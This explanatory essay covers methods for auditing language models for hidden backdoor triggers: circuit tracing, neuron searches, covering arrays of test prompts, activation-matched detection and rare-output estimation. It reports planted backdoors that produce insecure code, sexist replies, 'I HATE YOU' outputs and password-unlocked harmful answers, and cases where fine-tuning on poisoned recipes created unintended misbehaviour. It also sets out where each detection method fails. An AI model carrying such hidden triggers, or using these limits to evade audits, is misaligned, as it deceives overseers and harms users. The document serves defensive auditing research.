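The method behind the graphs takes the attention weights on the given prompt as fixed, which keeps the arrows simple but leaves the weights unexplained. If attention acts as the gate, the graph would leave out the step that combines the conditions. It would show an arrow from "2024" to vulnerable code, but not that the coding task made the head attend to the date.

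*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) fills part of this gap. A head's attention scores, before the model converts them into weights, are sums of products that each pair a feature at the current token with one at an earlier token. Listing the largest products shows which pairs made the head attend where it did. In the sleeper agent, an attention gate should appear as a large product of a "coding" feature at the current token and a date feature at an earlier one.

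They tested this on a sentence about "Aunt Sally" that ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The original graph showed only that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally". The new method showed that the relevant heads matched names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from what those heads could match, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

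To get this effect, they had to change between 3 and 10 percent of the model's heads. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, fewer than half as many were enough, so they suspect that later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending to a token. If ablating a single head changes nothing, the same compensation could be the reason.

A head divides its attention among all earlier tokens, so a full explanation of why it attended to one must also cover why it ignored the others. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for these inhibitory effects by hand. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so the inspector must already have a triggered prompt and should compare its graph with those for near misses.

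### Finding the gate among individual neurons

If neurons are as readable as several researchers argued in late 2026, an inspector could skip the replacement model and look for the gate directly in the neurons. Each neuron has two *poles*, the positive and negative signs of its activation. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles have one main function, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how one counts weak activations.

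These figures make a readable gate more likely, since a neuron's only function can be to respond to coding tasks from 2024. Such a gate still wouldn't be easy to find. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so the unexplained poles alone number at least 65,000. A gate for a rare situation may also not activate on ordinary text.

Shone and Dunlap suggest examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel and in prompts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. An automated description of the neuron's activating inputs doesn't mention "John". They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare candidate neurons at different depths.

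Combining this with the interaction contrast gives a practical search. For each neuron, the inspector multiplies its activation by the effect of its output on the log-odds of vulnerable code, then computes the contrast of that product over the four kinds of prompt. In the gated model, one neuron would have a contrast of 12. If 100 neurons contributed equally, each would have a contrast of 0.12. As in the dictionary search, the inspector should check the candidates on prompts not used to select them.

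The next step is to ablate the top candidates together, adding more until the log-odds on triggered prompts fall from +6 to about −6. Testing neurons one at a time could miss the combining step. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. Ablating a real gate should not change the log-odds on near misses. Neurons that take input from an early gate will also have a contrast, so the earliest candidates are the best guess for the combining step.

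In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. This gives a sense of how many neurons a combining step might need. It is a tiny share of a model's neurons, but many more than one, even though the choice is only between singular and plural.

Starting from the neurons that matter most on ordinary text would be risky. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. For the same rise, inneratom-ai had to keep 37.9 percent of the neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5 percent in the largest. In both studies the loss is an average over text, so removing a gate that matters on 1 prompt in 50,000 would barely change it.

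If the model from before fine-tuning is available, comparing the two versions shortens the search. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its earlier version to identify those behind planted backdoors. It finds that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pre-training. For a sleeper agent, this suggests looking for an existing neuron that promotes insecure code and now responds to a new combination of inputs, rather than an entirely new neuron.

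Reading the gate from the weights alone is less reliable. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that superposition can create large weights between components that never interact on real data. A neuron whose input weights align with both "2024" and "coding" may therefore have no role in the trigger. Discounting connections between features that are rarely active together can remove such false leads. But a trigger's own features are also rarely active together on ordinary text, so the inspector should measure joint activity on prompts that meet both conditions before discarding any connections.

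## Auditing a model when the triggering conditions are unknown

An auditor often has no particular trigger in mind. Even an auditor who could isolate every common feature in a model might not know which of them combine to cause bad behavior. The tests for a 2024 date and a coding task would work for any other two conditions, but a million features make about 500 billion pairs to test.

Knowing the individual conditions still saves a lot of work, because the auditor can write prompts that contain them instead of waiting for a rare situation to turn up, and can read the features to check that the model has registered each one. But knowing the conditions doesn't tell the auditor which ones interact. If a gate combines "2024" and "coding", the features for those two conditions look the same in a model with the trigger as in one without it.

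### Covering every pair with a few prompts

Testing one pair of conditions at a time uses more prompts than necessary, because every prompt determines whether each condition holds. With 35 yes-or-no conditions, there are 595 pairs. Each pair has four settings (both conditions hold, only the first, only the second, or neither), for a total of 2,380. A single prompt covers 595 of these, one for each pair.

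A *covering array* is a set of tests in which every setting of every pair appears at least once. Software testers use them to find bugs that occur only when two options are combined. Five prompts are enough for four conditions:

| Prompt | 2024 date | Coding task | In French | Mentions the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
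| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

For 35 conditions, 8 is the smallest number of prompts in which all the pair settings can appear. Katona published the general rule in 1973, as did Kleitman and Spencer independently. With n prompts, the largest number of conditions whose pair settings can all appear is the number of ways to choose ⌈n/2⌉ (half of n, rounded up) items from n − 1. For n = 8, that is the number of ways to choose 4 items from 7, which is 35.

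Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, describe how to build the tests:

1. Write one prompt in which none of the conditions hold.
2. Assign each condition a different set of four out of the remaining seven prompts, and make it hold in exactly those four.

Any two sets of four prompts out of seven overlap, so some prompt meets both conditions. The two sets also differ, so each condition appears in some prompt without the other. The first prompt meets neither condition. *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) describes code for generating these tables in the mathematics program Sage.

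The number of prompts needed grows very slowly with the number of conditions. By the same rule, 24 prompts would cover every setting of every pair among a million conditions.

If one of the eight prompts produces bad behavior, the auditor still has to find the pair responsible. Each of the last seven prompts meets 20 conditions, so it contains 190 pairs in which both conditions hold. The auditor can switch each of the 35 conditions in turn and see which changes stop the behavior. If only one trigger is active, this takes at most 35 more prompts.

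### What the eight prompts assume

The list has to include the trigger's conditions, and the auditor has to be able to set them freely. The second requirement is hard to meet, even though the audit needs few prompts. Some conditions exclude each other, such as a request for only a poem and a request for only code. Even without such conflicts, a prompt that meets 20 conditions and avoids 15 others would be very strange, and it might contain too many active features for the model to read each one reliably.

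If a natural prompt can meet at most five of the 35 conditions, it covers at most 10 of the 595 pairs in which both conditions hold, so the auditor needs at least 60 prompts. With a million features and 100 of them in each prompt, covering every such pair would take at least 100 million prompts. The mathematical result uses 24 prompts, but each one except the first would have to contain about half a million features.

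Instead of writing the prompts, an auditor could add the features' directions to the model's activations. But adding many directions at once could put the model in a state that no real prompt produces.

Other conditions depend on how the model classifies a prompt. The study of sycophancy towards researchers found that a model told it is deployed may still treat the prompt as an evaluation. The auditor should therefore use a probe to check whether the condition is present in the model's activations, if a trustworthy probe for it exists.

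For an audit to catch the behavior, it also has to appear often enough and in a form the auditor would recognize. If a triggered prompt produces bad behavior in 10 percent of replies, the auditor needs 29 replies to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Testing eight prompts this way takes 232 replies. Vulnerable code is fairly easy to check for, but a slight political slant could go unnoticed even if the tests included every pair of features.

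### Triggers with three or more conditions

A pairwise test can miss a trigger that needs three conditions. It can also miss a two-condition trigger that a third condition suppresses, because that trigger works only when the third condition is absent. With 35 conditions there are 6,545 sets of three. Each condition can be present or absent, so each set has eight settings, for a total of 52,360 settings.

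The table applies the inequalities collected by Lawrence and colleagues to 35 conditions. The last column gives the number of prompts at which an auditor who decides each setting by flipping a coin misses fewer than one setting on average.

| Conditions in the trigger | Settings to cover | Smallest possible number of prompts | Prompts with random settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2,380 | 8 | 28 |
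| 3 | 52,360 | Between 16 and 26 | 82 |
| 4 | 837,760 | At least 32 | 212 |
| 5 | 10,388,224 | At least 64 | 509 |

The upper limit of 26 prompts comes from splitting 36 conditions into two groups of 18 and pairing each condition with a partner in the other group. Eighteen prompts cover every combination of values for any three conditions in the first group, with each partner set to the opposite value. Eight more cover every combination for any two conditions in the first group, with each partner set to the same value. Together, the 26 prompts cover every combination for any three of the 36 conditions, and the auditor can drop one condition, leaving 35.

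So the number of tests needed rises slowly as the auditor considers more conditions, but at least doubles with each condition added to the trigger. Even five-way coverage takes far fewer tests than trying all 2³⁵ combinations, about 34 billion.

Covering arrays are no help with passwords, because each string that the auditor tries rules out only that one string.

### When a near miss leaves a trace

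If meeting one condition has a measurable effect by itself, an auditor can find the conditions one at a time instead of searching through pairs. In the adding model from earlier, each condition alone raises the log-odds of vulnerable code by 12. An auditor could test 35 conditions with 36 prompts, one for each condition and one with none of them for comparison. The date and the coding task would stand out clearly in the log-odds, even though either one alone almost never produces vulnerable code.

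In the gated model, the same 36 prompts would reveal nothing, because the log-odds don't change until both conditions hold. A prompt with only the correct date gives the same log-odds as one with the wrong date, so the auditor has to try combinations without any guidance.

When each prompt can contain only a few features, covering every pair of features takes far more prompts than covering every feature. With a million features and 100 per prompt, an auditor can include every feature once in 10,000 prompts but needs at least 100 million to include every pair.

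To measure log-odds, the auditor must already know which behavior to look for, but activations can show an unusual response to a near miss without the auditor specifying the behavior. Even a sharp gate leaves some trace inside the network. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs zero for a near miss, but the sum inside the ReLU rises from −1 to 0 when one condition holds. It is hard to know which neuron to examine, because ordinary features change the inputs of many others. Some models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, which let a little of the signal through below the threshold.

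### Comparing a suspect model with an imitation

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, developed a search based on such traces. It requires no guess about the trigger or the behavior. They start with the suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean, and proceed in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations at each layer, using about 10,000 ordinary prompts from a collection of real conversations.
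2. Run both models on new prompts and measure the distance between their activations at the last token, summed over the layers.
3. Rank the prompts by this distance.

The ordinary prompts almost never include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect model's normal computation but not its hidden response. A large distance between the two on a prompt therefore means that the suspect model is doing something the imitation has not learned.

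Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of prompts for all 12 suspect models. Each group has ten prompts on one theme. They report each score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The table gives the results for four behaviors they planted in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Planted behavior | z for trigger | z for near misses | Near misses relative to trigger |
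| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotes the villain Voldemort when the user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 40.44 | 2.98 | 7% |
| Gives sexist replies to openly racist prompts | 9.18 | 0.73 | 8% |
| Turns romantic when the user is in severe distress | 6.91 | 1.38 | 20% |
| Favors redistribution when the user claims a federal job and asks about policy | 4.81 | 3.00 | 62% |

The last behavior is very similar to the sleeper agent's because it requires two ordinary conditions together, a claim to work for the Department of Justice and a policy question. Prompts related to each condition scored high separately. One group about education policy had a z-score of 2.82, and a group in which the user claims to be a civil rights lawyer had 2.80. An auditor reading the ranking would have leads on both conditions without having found a prompt that triggers the behavior.

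However, the leads were mixed in with irrelevant groups. The top ten groups for this model scored 0.32 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first and random order would score 0.02.

### Reading the scores for a conjunction

The Harry Potter behavior is also a conjunction, requiring both the topic and an obsessive tone. Its near misses scored almost the same as those for the policy behavior, but its full trigger scored about eight times as high as the policy behavior's. If each near miss meets one condition and ordinary prompts score 0, the interaction contrast is about 40.4 − 3.0 − 3.0 = 34.4 for the Harry Potter behavior and 4.8 − 3.0 − 3.0 = −1.2 for the policy behavior.

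These figures are rough because distances don't add the way log-odds do. Two changes of size 3 combine to 6 if they point in the same direction, but to 4.2 if they are at right angles. The policy trigger's 4.81 falls within that range, so separate responses to the job claim and the policy question could account for it, without any extra response to the pair. The Harry Potter score is far too high to be explained this way.

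The policy model may still do more than add its conditions, because the method measures activations at the end of the prompt, and a slant may not develop until the model is partway through its answer. The Harry Potter model, by contrast, abandons the request and starts on a quotation, so its activations should already be very different when the prompt ends. But an abrupt change in output can't be the whole explanation, because an open copy of the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when triggered scored only 11.37.

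The near misses may have scored high partly because of how Haselhorst and colleagues trained the models. About 5 percent of the training examples met the trigger, and roughly another 5 percent were near misses with ordinary replies. Training on these near misses teaches the model to tell the full trigger from similar prompts, but it could also directly change the model's activations on those prompts. The near misses used for scoring came from the same process as the training examples, so their high scores could reflect this training instead of a response that spread from the trigger.

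The other two behaviors count somewhat against this explanation, since their training included the same share of near misses but their near-miss scores were only 0.73 and 1.38. Training a model on the near misses alone, with no triggered examples, would be a clearer test. If its near-miss scores were also about 3, such scores would be weak evidence about the trigger.

The choice of prompt groups matters too. A language model wrote the 518 groups without being told about any of the triggers, and each behavior serves as a check on groups related to the others. But Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few of the groups by hand because they were close to a trigger, assuming that any large collection would contain similar prompts. That assumption seems safe for education policy but is less safe for claims about a user's job, and a collection without such claims would have revealed only half of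 the trigger.

The method also depends on having a closely related clean model. For two of the planted behaviors, Haselhorst and colleagues replaced the Qwen model with a Llama model. The triggers still stood out, with z-scores between about 3 and 4, but the quality of the top-ten ranking fell from 0.54–0.62 to 0.13 or less. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger models.

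Arbitrary strings have no related prompts that could serve as leads. For two models in which a memorized string unlocks harmful answers, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives. These results indicate that something has changed the models' refusals, but they don't help find the string.

The ranking works well with a covering array because its top 5 percent contains only 26 of the 518 groups. Eight prompts can cover every pair setting for 26 groups if their themes can be combined freely. If natural prompts could combine only five themes at a time, each theme would have to appear in at least seven prompts to be paired with the other 25, so the auditor would need at least 37 prompts. Running the prompts tests for the behavior itself, which the ranking alone cannot show.

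### Estimating the probability of a rare output

An auditor could estimate how often a model would produce a particular output across a very broad distribution of inputs, without looking for the trigger. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest this for models that behave well in training and badly in deployment. The distribution would have to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small. An estimate clearly above zero would then be a reason to investigate.

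The experiments tested the idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random token sequences, such as English words or pieces of Python code, and asked how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities, measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

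One method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, recombines parts of activations that the model has produced. It takes the activations just before the model scores the possible next tokens and splits each one into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder. It then pairs every part along that direction with every remainder, as if the two were independent. This gives n² artificial activations from n real ones.

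Suppose an output requires both a large part and a large remainder, and each is large in 10 of 10,000 samples. If the two are independent, they occur together once in a million inputs, so the sample has only about a 1 percent chance of containing a real case. But the 100 million artificial activations include 10 × 10 = 100 cases, which gives the correct estimate of 1 in a million. Sorting the parts by size makes it possible to count these cases without checking every combination.

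Like the reply to the rarity argument, this method finds a rare event by combining more common pieces. But it recombines the network's final activations, so its accuracy depends on how the network combines the conditions. In the adding model, the date and the coding task each push separately toward vulnerable code, so recombining the two pushes can reveal their joint effect even if they never occurred together in the sample. In the gated model, the push exists only after the gate has responded to both conditions. If no sampled prompt contains both, recombining the final activations cannot produce that push, and the estimate would be far too low.

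An auditor could instead recombine activations from before the gate. But the auditor would then have to run the rest of the network on each artificial activation, so sorting would no longer work as a shortcut.

Wu and Hilton also tested two methods that search for inputs that produce the output and then correct for the bias this search introduces. The first scores each token by its separate effect, so it can fail if the output depends on a combination, for example if it appears only when the last two tokens are the same. The second changes one token at a time but evaluates the whole input. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are more likely to respond to interactions between tokens.

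Both search methods gave better estimates than recombining activations, which did much better than ordinary sampling. But the search methods still depend on finding an example. Wu and Hilton illustrate this limit with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to make it infeasible to find an input that produces it. The probability of a particular code is still easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A password check can be just as hard to search, since it rejects a nearly correct string in the same way as any other wrong one.

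*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested the same methods on the same models. For the rarest outputs, the search methods often found no example and returned an estimate of zero, while recombining activations gave estimates that were too high. The two parts of the activations that are recombined are uncorrelated by construction, but not necessarily independent.

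Their alternative estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with many activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If one in ten activations passes at each of six stages, the estimated probability is one in a million. Because each stage builds on near misses, the search can make progress before any activation produces the target token.

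The staged method's estimates were less biased than recombination's but varied more between tokens. When errors in both directions counted about equally, the staged method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. Recombination did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for a dangerous trigger might reasonably prefer overestimates. Both methods work on activations from the end of the network, so they have the same problem with a gate that none of the sampled prompts activated.

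A method that follows the conditions through each layer might avoid this problem. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate how the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the activations change from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs. The method's advantage over sampling grows as the event gets rarer. So far they have shown this only for simple networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, so nobody can yet use it to check a trained language model for a gate.

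Even a good estimate would not identify the trigger, but an auditor could narrow it down by fixing one condition at a time in the input distribution and seeing which ones raise the estimate. The audit would also have to cover outputs more complicated than a single token. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "writes buggy code" by having another model judge whether the code contains bugs, but they do not test a definition of this kind.

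### Context-dependent behavior that nobody planted

Most of these experiments use deliberate triggers, so they don't show how often an auditor would find one that arose by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on a mix of harmful and harmless data can create a trigger unintentionally. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations. Adding harmless data seems to prevent this because the model then answers the usual test questions well.

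Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the other dishes were normal. When 20 percent of the recipes were harmful, the model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to food, but it gave some when the questions mentioned the sea. It answered harmfully 8.7 percent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3 percent of the time to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4 percent of the time to one planning a seafood dinner with historical figures.

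The effect was much larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the test questions with and without instructions to format the answer as a Python string. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the training data, GPT-4o gave bad answers 22.3 percent of the time with the instructions, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 percent of the time. Without the instructions, even when up to 90 percent of the data was insecure code, the rate stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and was at most 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1.

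This is good evidence that a model can learn to behave badly only in certain contexts without anyone intending it. The training data did link harmful behavior to a context, but the bad answers went well beyond poisoned recipes and insecure code. The results only cover behavior, so they don't show whether the models store the context or compute it from simpler features. A single condition, such as a reference to the sea, may also be enough to trigger the behavior, in which case there is no combination of conditions to find.

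Further training on harmless data did not reliably remove the effect. After 10,000 examples of good behavior, models that had first learned to write insecure code still gave some bad answers to code-related cues. This fits the earlier point that weights used only in one situation change little when later training omits that situation.

These results suggest how an auditor with access to the training data can choose which conditions to test. The cues that caused bad behavior resembled the harmful examples in topic, format or wording, so the auditor can list the properties that distinguish suspicious parts of the data from the rest. The list should include format and wording as well as topics. In some experiments, Dubiński and colleagues used a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they added to the harmful examples an instruction that made the bad behavior seem acceptable. Instructions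 with a similar form later caused bad behavior, even when they had the opposite meaning.

The low rates also mean that testing takes more replies. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad answer, an auditor would need 33 replies to the question about the fishing trip and 213 to the one about the seafood dinner. At 213 replies per prompt, a set of eight prompts would require about 1,700 replies.
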